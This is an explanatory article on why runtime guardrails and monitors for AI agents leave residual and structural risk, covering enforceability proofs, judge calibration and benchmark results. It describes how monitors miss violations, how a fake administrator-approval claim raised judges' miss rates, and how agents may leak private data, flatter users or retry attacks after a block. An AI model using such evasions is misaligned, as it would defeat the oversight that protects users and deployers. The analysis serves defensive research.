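# Residual and structural risks that runtime controls on AI systems cannot remove

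## What residual risk is and which risks runtime controls miss

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. For example, a seat belt makes injury in a crash less likely and less severe, but some risk of injury remains. Companies that deploy AI systems now use the term too. Many of their measures are checks that act while a system is working, such as a filter on what users type or a rule that a person must approve payments. These checks make errors, and they miss harm that doesn't pass through the points in the system where they act.

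The usual definitions of risk and residual risk come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published for people who write product standards. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains once risk reduction measures are in place. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies a control. Because every product contains hazards and keeps some residual risk, the guide treats "safety" as freedom only from intolerable risk and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". ISO 31073, a general risk-management vocabulary reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), adds that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified and that a control does not always have the effect people assumed.

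A runtime control allows, blocks, delays, changes or escalates what an AI system does while it is running. Developers often call it a guardrail. Its monitor is the part that observes and judges inputs, outputs or actions. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as send email, edit files or move money. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes an agent's guardrail as a monitor that looks at each proposed action and can stop it, alter it or refer it to somebody else before the agent carries it out. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes six outcomes for such a check besides yes and no: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back.

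### One request and four checks

An online shop's support agent might receive the message "Cancel order 123". OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for agent developers, uses almost the same example.

An input filter reads the message before the main model does. In OpenAI's sample code, a separate model decides whether the customer is asking for help with maths homework, and if so, the run stops. Developers can also run the filter and the main model in parallel, which saves time, but the agent then starts work before the filter has finished.

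The message passes, and the main model proposes calling the cancellation tool for order 123. A permission check then tests whether the shop's rules allow this agent to cancel orders and whether order 123 belongs to this customer. The developer has also marked the tool as needing human approval, because a cancellation has consequences outside the conversation. The run stops, the program records the pending action, an employee approves or rejects it, and the run resumes from its saved state. The agent then writes a reply, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. The filter might, for instance, remove another customer's address.

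OpenAI warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the tools a developer has attached them to. If a support agent hands a case to a refunds agent, no input guardrail checks what the refunds agent receives.

Suppose, though, that all four checks run correctly, but the agent has misread a customer's long complaint as a request to cancel. The order belongs to the customer, the agent has permission to cancel it, the employee has already approved two hundred cancellations that day and approves this one, and the reply is polite. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, lists this kind of event first among its residual risks. A policy can forbid arguments already known to be bad, but it cannot determine whether a permitted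 action is wise. Approval gates leave that judgment to humans, which adds delay and leads to what the design calls approval fatigue.

A related problem is that individually permitted steps can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages outside the company, but reading the file and then sending its contents in a message would leak it. Tallam argues that most existing permission systems evaluate each request separately and so cannot detect this. The proposed fix is a check that uses the session's history. This is sensible for one session inside one company, but it doesn't catch steps spread over many sessions, or over companies that share no records.

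### What a filter leaves over

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic visible. A service handles a million sessions a day, and in 100 of them somebody attempts something harmful. A filter catches 99% of the attempts, so one a day gets through:

1,000,000 sessions × 0.0001 harmful × 0.01 missed = 1 a day

If the service grows to ten million sessions with the same share of harmful attempts, there will be 1,000 attempts and ten will get through, even though the filter is no worse than before. The number of people harmed depends on the traffic as well as the filter's catch rate.

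The sum is also generous in treating 99% as a constant, because someone who can try again has a 1% chance each time, and a hundred independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate itself can also drop. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) points out that filters trained on past jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse) may not recognise new ones.

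Suppose that in 50 of the original million sessions the agent also tells a customer something false, and the customer loses money by believing it. The filter does not test for this harm, so all 50 sessions remain. Counting both harms, the service has gone from 150 bad sessions a day to 51. If the company then buys a better filter that catches 99.9% of attempts, the total falls from 51 to 50.1.

### Three parts of residual risk

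The one attempt that slips through each day is a miss by a control that covers the harm. Better detection shrinks this part.

Residual risk also includes risk that a deployer knows about and could reduce, but leaves because reducing it would mean giving up too much. A stricter threshold might stop that last attempt. If it also turned away one legitimate customer in a thousand, the shop would lose about a thousand sessions a day to stop one attempt. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes the same trade-off in general terms: stricter runtime policies lower the risk of catastrophe but may block harmless unusual cases. ISO 31073 calls this choice risk acceptance, an informed decision to take a particular risk. In some fields the law limits such decisions through rules such as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

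The 50 false answers are neither of these. They are outside the control's scope, so adjusting the filter does not change their number. The discussion below covers this part of residual risk.

Adding controls can change which harms are covered. If the shop added a check that compares the agent's statements with the order database, some of the 50 would become a covered harm, though the check would miss some cases. A claim that controls cannot catch a harm therefore needs an argument, such as that the monitor lacks the necessary information or that the harm is not present in any single session. Proofs can settle this for certain kinds of rule, but for most there is only evidence.

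Published lists of residual risks tend to mix these parts. Khoo and colleagues, who work on rules for AI agents in Singapore's government, name weak controls and risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact. The project page of their agency, GovTech, adds human factors such as misconfiguration and stolen credentials, and risks specific to a field such as medicine. The combined list is a helpful checklist, but it doesn't show a deployer which items a better filter would fix. Under the ISO wording, acceptance is an informed decision, so nobody can accept a risk that nobody has identified. A company that launches with such a risk still carries it.

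### Where the unreachable part comes from

One source of residual risk is model architecture, the way a model is built. A language model writes by choosing each next fragment of text according to learned probabilities, without looking up facts. If someone asks a chatbot for court rulings that support a claim against a landlord, it may cite one that does not exist. This is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. A filter for insults or private data won't catch it, because the sentence is polite and well formed. Khoo and colleagues call a hallucination perhaps tolerable in marketing copy but entirely unacceptable in a legal context.

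Training data is another source of residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites several studies in which language models were less safe and less capable in languages with little available text. A parent who asks about a child's fever in one of these languages may get a worse answer than one who asks in English. A runtime control can block that answer or refer the parent to a nurse, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model never acquired.

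The remaining source is aggregate use, the combined effect of many systems and many people. For example, thirty pupils might each ask an assistant to help plan an essay. Each session provides ordinary, useful help, but the teacher receives thirty essays with much the same argument, and the pupils have had less practice developing their own. The harm doesn't appear in any single session, so a monitor that reviews sessions individually has nothing to flag.

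Ziosi and colleagues argue that harm often comes from the sum of a system's behaviour across contexts. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. In the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, the model had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, over months and in many separate chats. Part of the failure was a missed detection, because the conversations also included harmful advice and instructions that a check on a single session could in principle have caught. But a session-by-session check could not have registered the accumulation over months.

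People call all three sources "structural", but they use the word in two senses. Engineers who call hallucination structural mean that it comes from how the model is made, while social scientists use the word for the incentives and dependencies between actors. It is clearer to call properties of the model "built-in" and to keep "structural risk" for harm that arises from how many systems, people and incentives interact, with no single system at fault. The distinction affects who can reduce the risk. A developer can at least try to retrain a model with a built-in flaw, but the thirty essays would not become much more varied if one pupil stopped using the assistant.

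### Accidents, misuse and structure

This sense of "structural" entered the AI debate largely through Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They drew a comparison with the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

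Structural risks differ from accidents and misuse in that changing one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk roughly the same. An accident or a case of misuse would have been much less likely if a particular engineer or criminal had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their most relevant example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The brake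 was a runtime control designed for this kind of harm and would probably have worked, but it could not change the incentives that led people to switch it off.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe also co-wrote, is Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems that match very skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it sorts risks into four categories. Misuse occurs when a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The paper splits the old category of accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent might overload a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural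 risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. By this definition, a runtime control on one system cannot prevent a structural harm by itself.

The plan then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because nobody is working against the developer, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing should reduce them a great deal. It leaves out structural risks because they form a much bigger category, each may need its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. Neither exclusion means that the risk is small in general. Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm on the scale of humanity, and they concede that the good record on human mistakes partly reflects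 that high bar. Their argument offers little reassurance about false legal citations or bad medical advice, which are far below the bar and far more common. They also say that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. Built-in risks, for example, fall into more than one area, since an invented court ruling looks like a mistake while a bias learned in training can count as misalignment under their broad notion of what a model "knows".

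The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are effects on labour markets and human autonomy. "Systemic" describes where the harm spreads, whereas "structural" describes how it arises, so job losses from automation can be both.

### Why guards come second

Safety engineers have a settled view of how much to rely on runtime checks. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks three ways to reduce risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It bases this order on experience that protection inherent to the product is likely to keep working, while even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions.

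Runtime controls are guards. In the shop, the safest design is an agent with no cancellation tool. If the agent has one, the permission check and the employee's approval are guards, and a notice that the assistant can make errors is information for users. Ziosi and colleagues order AI measures similarly, putting changes to training data and the model ahead of monitors and guardrails. Guards also add hazards. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that everybody has to trust its isolation software and policy engine too, so a flaw in either gives attackers a new way in.

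The order applies less neatly to AI. A manufacturer who removes a blade knows it is gone, but AI developers mostly can't be sure that something they tried to remove from a model is gone. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering the training data can robustly prevent a model from acquiring complex scientific and engineering knowledge, but works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Methods that try to delete a capability after training suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. For some harms, a design-time measure may therefore be as fragile as a guard, and a developer has to show case by case which is stronger.

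Structural risk fits the order worst, because Guide 51 covers products and systems and the people who supply and use them. None of its steps addresses harm that arises among many suppliers. Ziosi and colleagues add a final "ecosystem" level, at which developers give governments, companies and civil society the information and tools to build their own defences.

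## Proofs about which rules a runtime monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have proved that there are rules no runtime monitor of a given kind can enforce, however well it is built. The earliest proofs predate language models and concern security software that watches an ordinary program and stops it before it does something forbidden.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which rules a runtime monitor can enforce. In this model, the monitor observes one run of a program step by step and can end the run. It has no information about what the program will do later or what the program would have done with other inputs. A trace is the sequence of actions in a run, and a prefix is the part of a trace up to some point.

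A rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, a monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file yet. Reading a file and then sending a message is called a bad prefix, because every possible continuation of it breaks the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. "Safety" is a technical term here, so even "never answer a customer" is a safety property.

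Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must evaluate each run separately, because it cannot observe other runs. It must reject a violating run after finitely many steps. It must also end a run as soon as the prefix is unacceptable, even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might halt before taking that step. Any rule a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

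A runtime monitor can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." Suppose an agent pays an invoice and no confirmation ever comes. The run breaks the rule, but at any point a confirmation could still arrive, so there is no bad prefix and no moment at which the monitor should act. Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

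A deadline only partly solves this. The rule "confirmed within 24 hours" has a bad prefix, which ends when the 24 hours run out. But stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing, so Schneider counts real-time limits like this one as safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this distinction into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe.

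The proofs also assume that the monitor observes every relevant action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule about files holds only for those included in the monitor's definition of "send". An agent that can write and run its own code presumably has many more ways to send a message.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can stop a program, suppress its actions and insert actions on its behalf. They can therefore hold an action back while the program carries on as if it had happened. For example, to enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation, the monitor holds the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the program never issues it, the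 payment never goes out, so the actions that reach the outside world always obey the rule. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any "renewal property", provided that a program can check finite runs against it and that doing nothing complies. A property is a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. All safety properties and some other rules qualify. But "every opened file is eventually closed" does not qualify if a program can have several files open at once, because it might always open a new file before closing the previous one. Every file would eventually be closed, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release the actions it had held back. Payments that each need their own confirmation would raise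 the same problem.

Holding back an action also fails if the action has to take effect before anyone can tell whether it was acceptable. In the paper's example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, watch what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. A monitor also can't hold back actions whose effect depends on when they happen. Many of the tools that companies give to agents perform actions like these. For example, if a supplier ships goods only after receiving payment, a monitor that holds the payment until the supplier confirms shipment will wait forever.

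### A theorem for agents that use tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* adapts this theory to agents whose actions take effect at once and cannot be undone. Its running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules:

- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
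- P3: send nothing further after the user revokes access.

The paper calls the monitor a gate. To enforce a rule, a gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through obey the rule whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies. Without the transparency requirement, a gate could trivially enforce rules like these three by blocking everything.

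The theorem makes strong assumptions. An oracle, written Π, must answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions without error, even when they call for judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate is deterministic and decides from the actions that have already gone through, the proposed action and the oracle's answers. Its memory consists of a finite set of states, some stored values and counters, such as a running total for each recipient and day. 𝒯 is the set of tests that the gate may perform on this memory, and RA[𝒯; Π] is everything that a machine of this type can recognise. The model assumes that blocking has no side effects, so it leaves out delays and retries.

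Let P be a rule that permits at least one trace, and let Good(P) be the set of finite sequences of actions that contain no bad prefix. Then:

a deterministic (𝒯; Π)-gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π]

A gate can enforce a rule exactly when every violation shows at a definite point that the gate can recognise.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate. If a machine can recognise the good sequences, the gate runs that machine alongside the agent and blocks each action that would turn a good sequence into a bad one. With a daily cap of €500 under P2, the gate allows a transfer of €300, blocks a further €250 to the same recipient, and would still allow €200. It blocks no transfers by an agent that stays within the cap.

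For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden trace x with no bad prefix, so each beginning of x is also the beginning of some permitted trace. If the agent proposes the steps of x one by one, the gate has the same information at each step as if the agent were following a permitted trace, so a transparent gate must allow the step. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts its soundness. In the payment example, x is "pay, then never confirm". The gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation might follow, and afterwards it has nothing left to block. For the recognition part, the sequences that a sound and transparent gate passes unchanged are exactly Good(P), so the gate itself is the required machine.

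The paper's own version of this argument contains a slip. Its formal definition of soundness counts only bad prefixes as violations, and x has none, so letting x through would not contradict that definition. The proof works if soundness means that the completed run obeys the rule, which is the meaning used above.

The limit still applies to a gate that chooses at random whether to block, rewrites the agent's actions, or refers cases to a person who is assumed to always return an acceptable action. The paper makes no claim about people who make mistakes, such as an employee who wrongly approves the two-hundredth cancellation of the day.

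Rules that a gate could enforce in principle can also cause problems for companies. The paper shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether that set would ever forbid anything. Such an algorithm exists for a more restricted language that covers P2 and P3.

P1 is harder to enforce than the other two rules because a gate can enforce it only as well as somebody can detect personal data, and real detectors make errors. (The paper handles those errors separately, with statistics.) A guard can also lack information it needs, even when its checks are accurate. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an app that checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready, after which the applicant edits a required field. A guard that has only the old result can't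 tell whether the edited draft is complete. Alglave and Cousot prove that a sound guard may accept only if every situation that fits its observations passes the checks. This guard must therefore refuse, even if the draft is complete, until somebody runs the check again.

### Rules about sets of runs

Even a complete record of a single run is not enough to check some rules. Suppose a company promises that its average response time over all runs is below one second. Whether a run with a four-second delay is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs were.

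*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such rules. It represents a system by the set T of all traces the system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of permitted traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, meaning that each trace is permitted on its own. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. This definition covers any rule about how traces relate to one another, such as a rule against thirty pupils handing in much the same essay.

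Many rules about secrets are also hyperproperties. Noninterference, for instance, requires that secret inputs not affect what an outsider observes. Two runs with the same public inputs but different secret inputs show a violation if their visible outputs differ. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if any violation can be demonstrated with k finite traces, so noninterference is 2-safety.

Blocking runs can violate some hyperproperties, though it never violates safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting the program to the third option leaves only runs that were permitted before, but the output now reveals the secret.

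### Two runs of a scheduling assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to agents. In its example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also read why each slot is busy. The times it offers may depend on which slots are free, but not on why the others are busy.

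Suppose two runs have the same free slots and differ only in why one other slot is busy. In the first run, that slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, it holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each message is acceptable on its own because it offers a free slot and gives no reason. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the offer depends on the private reason. A colleague who had noticed this pattern could learn about the interview from the offer of slot 11.

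Pandey and colleagues state the rule for a set S of runs as follows:

for all t, t′ in S: if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

low(t) is the request and any other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the private context the agent can read. D picks out the part of that context which the purpose authorises, in this case whether each slot is free. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the aspects of it that matter for the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. Somebody has to choose D and α, which Pandey and colleagues admit can take substantial judgement in a realistic workflow.

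The central theorem is that a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this rule. Consider a set that contains only one run, t. The rule then compares t only with itself, and since α(obs(t)) equals itself, the rule holds. Every run therefore complies when taken alone, so flagging any run would be a false alarm, and the monitor can never flag one.

The proof applies however capable the monitor is, so a better model would not help. It does depend on what counts as a false alarm, and an alarm on the interview run could be considered correct because that assistant really was leaking. A further theorem in the paper resolves this objection for assistants that behave partly at random, as language models usually do. One assistant might choose slot 11 at random and another because of the interview, and both runs can contain the same request, free slots and offer.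 A monitor that receives only these must treat the two assistants alike, so it either raises a false alarm about the harmless one or misses the leaky one.

The limit disappears if the agent has no freedom in what it discloses. For example, a company could require the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot. A monitor could then work out the correct offer from the calendar and check each run separately. Pandey and colleagues show that their overall policy reduces to a single-run rule in such cases. But the assistant may be less useful to a user who would prefer a later slot.

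Schneider found that two monitors running together enforce both of their rules. This is consistent with the paper's claim that local permissions do not add up to a global one, because the two monitors together enforce only what they already enforce separately, and no single-run monitor enforces the purpose rule exactly.

### What nine models and six guardrails detect

Pandey and colleagues also tested how language models behave as monitors in this situation. They gave nine models the steps of the two scheduling runs one at a time, in ten versions of the scenario with three repetitions each. Eight of the models never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in 3 of the 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials where both runs offered the same slot, so it was probably just being cautious. Each of the nine models blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an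 outsider, in all 30 trials, so they were not simply approving everything.

When the same models received both runs together, eight of them flagged the problem in all 30 trials. Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17, which suggests that a model can have the right information and still not use it well. The published table has no count of false alarms for pairs of harmless runs, so these results don't establish how practical the paired check would be.

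Pandey and colleagues also assessed six published guardrails against eight kinds of violation, two of which concern purpose. They worked out from each guardrail's design what it could observe, without running the software, and credited it with every violation that a monitor observing the same things could detect.

| Guardrail | Kinds of violation covered, out of 8 | Covers the two-run purpose violation |
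|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call by a person | 0 | no |
| Task Shield | 1 | no |
| RTBAS | 3 | no |
| CaMeL | 5 | no |
| Fides | 7 | no |
| SAFEFLOW | 7 | no |

The last column follows from the theorem, since none of the six designs compares runs. The other numbers depend on how Pandey and colleagues classify violations and interpret each design. The zero for human approval seems too low, because an attentive person would sometimes recognise an action unrelated to the task. Fides and SAFEFLOW track where sensitive data goes, and they cover one of the seven kinds of violation only by accepting some false alarms.

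### A gap that a better monitor closed

A single-run monitor can prevent some failures that build up over several actions, even though they may look like the scheduling problem. Pandey and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-30B as an agent on a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but without a guard the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total and refused any disclosure beyond the limit reduced the failures to 0 in 60 and blocked nothing in 120 control runs without a violation.

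The theory predicts this result. "Never disclose more than the agreed total" is a safety property, like the daily cap on transfers, because a violation occurs at a definite action within one run. The guard that failed was not keeping a running total. A deployer who finds that individually approved actions have added up to something harmful can therefore check whether the whole harm occurred within one run. If it did, a monitor that keeps track of earlier actions may be enough. The experiment covers only one synthetic task, and a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

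### Comparing runs or accepting false alarms

The theorem rules out only monitors that examine single runs and never raise a false alarm. It is easier to allow false alarms than to examine more than one run. A monitor could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, as in Schneider's rule about files and messages. This prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless offers. Schneider had already pointed out that monitors presented as preventing information leaks enforce some stricter rule of this sort.

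The alternative is to compare runs, either while the system is working or in an audit beforehand. The runs should differ only in the private context. Two real users rarely have calendars that match in every other respect, so an auditor will usually have to construct the pairs. One pair is not enough for a model that behaves randomly, because two offers can differ by chance. The auditor needs many runs, and Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of them can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent.

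One such audit tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling episodes. The first analysis reported a statistically significant leak, but the raw outputs showed that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. The analysis software had picked up a difference in wording. Correcting this error left no leaks, which puts the leak rate on this task below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. This result covers one model on one task, and the next model may behave differently.

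A developer can also avoid the problem by giving the part of the system that writes the offer only the list of free slots, so that the private reasons cannot influence the offer. Pandey and colleagues note that this requires an extra execution and loses any benefit the private context might have provided. For example, an assistant that can't read the calendar entries might propose a meeting for the hour after a funeral.

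Separating the data this way works for secrets, where the aim is to keep one input from affecting the output. It would not prevent the thirty similar essays, which contain no secret. If the pupils used different assistants, no company could compare all the essays.

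## Proofs about monitors that make mistakes or compute less than the model

The theorem about gates assumed an oracle that determines without error whether an email contains personal data. In practice, developers use a judge, often a language model, that gives each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The judge's false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of violations that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

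Even if both rates are low, most alarms can be wrong. The filter in the earlier example caught 99 of the 100 harmful attempts in a million sessions and missed one. Suppose a judge does equally well on a million agent actions, 100 of which break a rule, but also wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones:

999,900 permitted actions × 0.01 = 9,999 wrongly blocked

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1% of alarms correct

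An employee who reviews the alarms will find about one real violation per hundred alarms, and will probably start to dismiss them without much thought. For half of the alarms to be correct, the judge would have to flag no more than about one permitted action in 10,000. Most of the alarms are false because violations are so rare. On a test set in which half the items are violations, 99% of the same judge's alarms would be correct.

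### The best trade-off for given information

*What Can Be Enforced?* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show how accurate a judge can be. The limit depends on what the judge can observe before an action, and on how common each observation is among violations and among permitted actions. For each miss rate β that a company tolerates, these determine the lowest achievable false-alarm rate, written roc(β). Combining several judges that use the same information cannot lower it.

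The best rule ranks observations by how many times more common they are among violations than among permitted actions, and blocks from the top of the list. Here is an invented example for emails to outsiders, where the judge can observe only three things:

| The email contains | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a phone number | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| a name but no phone number | 39% | 18% | about 2 |
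| neither | 1% | 80% | about 0.01 |

Blocking only emails with phone numbers misses 40% of violations and blocks 2% of permitted emails. Also blocking emails with names cuts the misses to 1% but blocks 20% of permitted emails. A larger model with the same three observations can't reach 1% misses while blocking fewer permitted emails. It would need more information, such as whether the phone number belongs to a business. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, though a particular judge may use it badly.

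In an experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), seven models had to tell honest assistants from sycophantic ones, which agree with whatever the user believes. As in the scheduling test, the judges did much better on average with two runs than with one. Both kinds of assistant give the same answer when the user is right, and judges who saw a single transcript of this sort correctly identified the assistant 49.6% of the time. With a second run in which the user took the opposite position, the average rose to 80.6%, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 49%.

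### A certificate that blocking everything can satisfy

A company rarely knows the best trade-off for its traffic, but it can choose a threshold using n known violations. It has the judge score them and picks a tolerated miss rate δ. For a task with one action, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1) × δ rounded down. If new violations are like the collected ones, a new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, so the chance of a miss is at most δ. This chance is an average over possible samples, so a company with an unlucky sample may have a higher miss rate.

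The guarantee holds even for a useless judge, because it limits only misses. If k is zero, the method meets the guarantee by blocking everything. With a 5% target, this happens whenever the company has fewer than 19 examples. For a task with 20 steps, the company needs at least 399 examples to avoid this, because the method divides the tolerated risk among the steps. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, but the company then needs a representative sample of whole tasks.

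*What Can Be Enforced?* reports a test of 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges' AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random permitted item, ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

At the 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. This says nothing about the judges, since each calibration used only half of the 35 violations and a perfect judge would have got the same threshold. The 10% target is more informative. There, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests. The 23 judges and four targets give 92 combinations:

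- 24 blocked everything.
- 26 had a miss rate within the target even at the upper end of its confidence interval.
- 42 met the target on average, but with too much uncertainty to confirm it.

The judges also had little information, because they received the text of each instruction but not its source. An attacker's request for a payment can read just like a customer's. A separate test used 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

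The guarantee also fails if attackers make new violations look different from the collected ones. In another test, the researcher added a short claim of administrator approval to all 35 violations and kept the threshold fixed. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, with Gemma-2-9B's rising from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

### When blocking changes what the agent does next

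The results so far assume that the gate doesn't affect what the agent proposes. An agent may respond to a block by trying something else, which changes the trade-off. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves this with two systems that behave identically and get identical scores until an action is blocked. After a block, the first never proposes another violation, but the second sometimes does. A gate that must prevent every violation therefore has to keep blocking the second system, including some of its permitted actions. A company can't tell which system it has from recordings made without a gate, so it needs to test with the gate running.

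The best rule for blocking actions may also need memory. In a small invented model of an agent that retries once, at a 5% risk of harm, a gate that stored the first score wrongly blocked an average of 0.55 actions per task, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

The paper also reports tests with a gate running, in which an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B attempted 949 tasks containing prompt injections (instructions planted in the material an agent reads).

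| Gate | Successful attacks, out of 949 | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, high threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, lower threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 to 30 was not statistically significant across the benchmark. The stricter gate clearly worked, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the task completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

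In a rerun of the other 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five succeeded only with it. The paper treats those five as proof that blocking can lead an agent to a different attack. That could well happen, but five cases are weak evidence because chance alone could explain them. Without any gate, the same tasks produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second.

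### Filters that compute less than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot guarantee safety. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.

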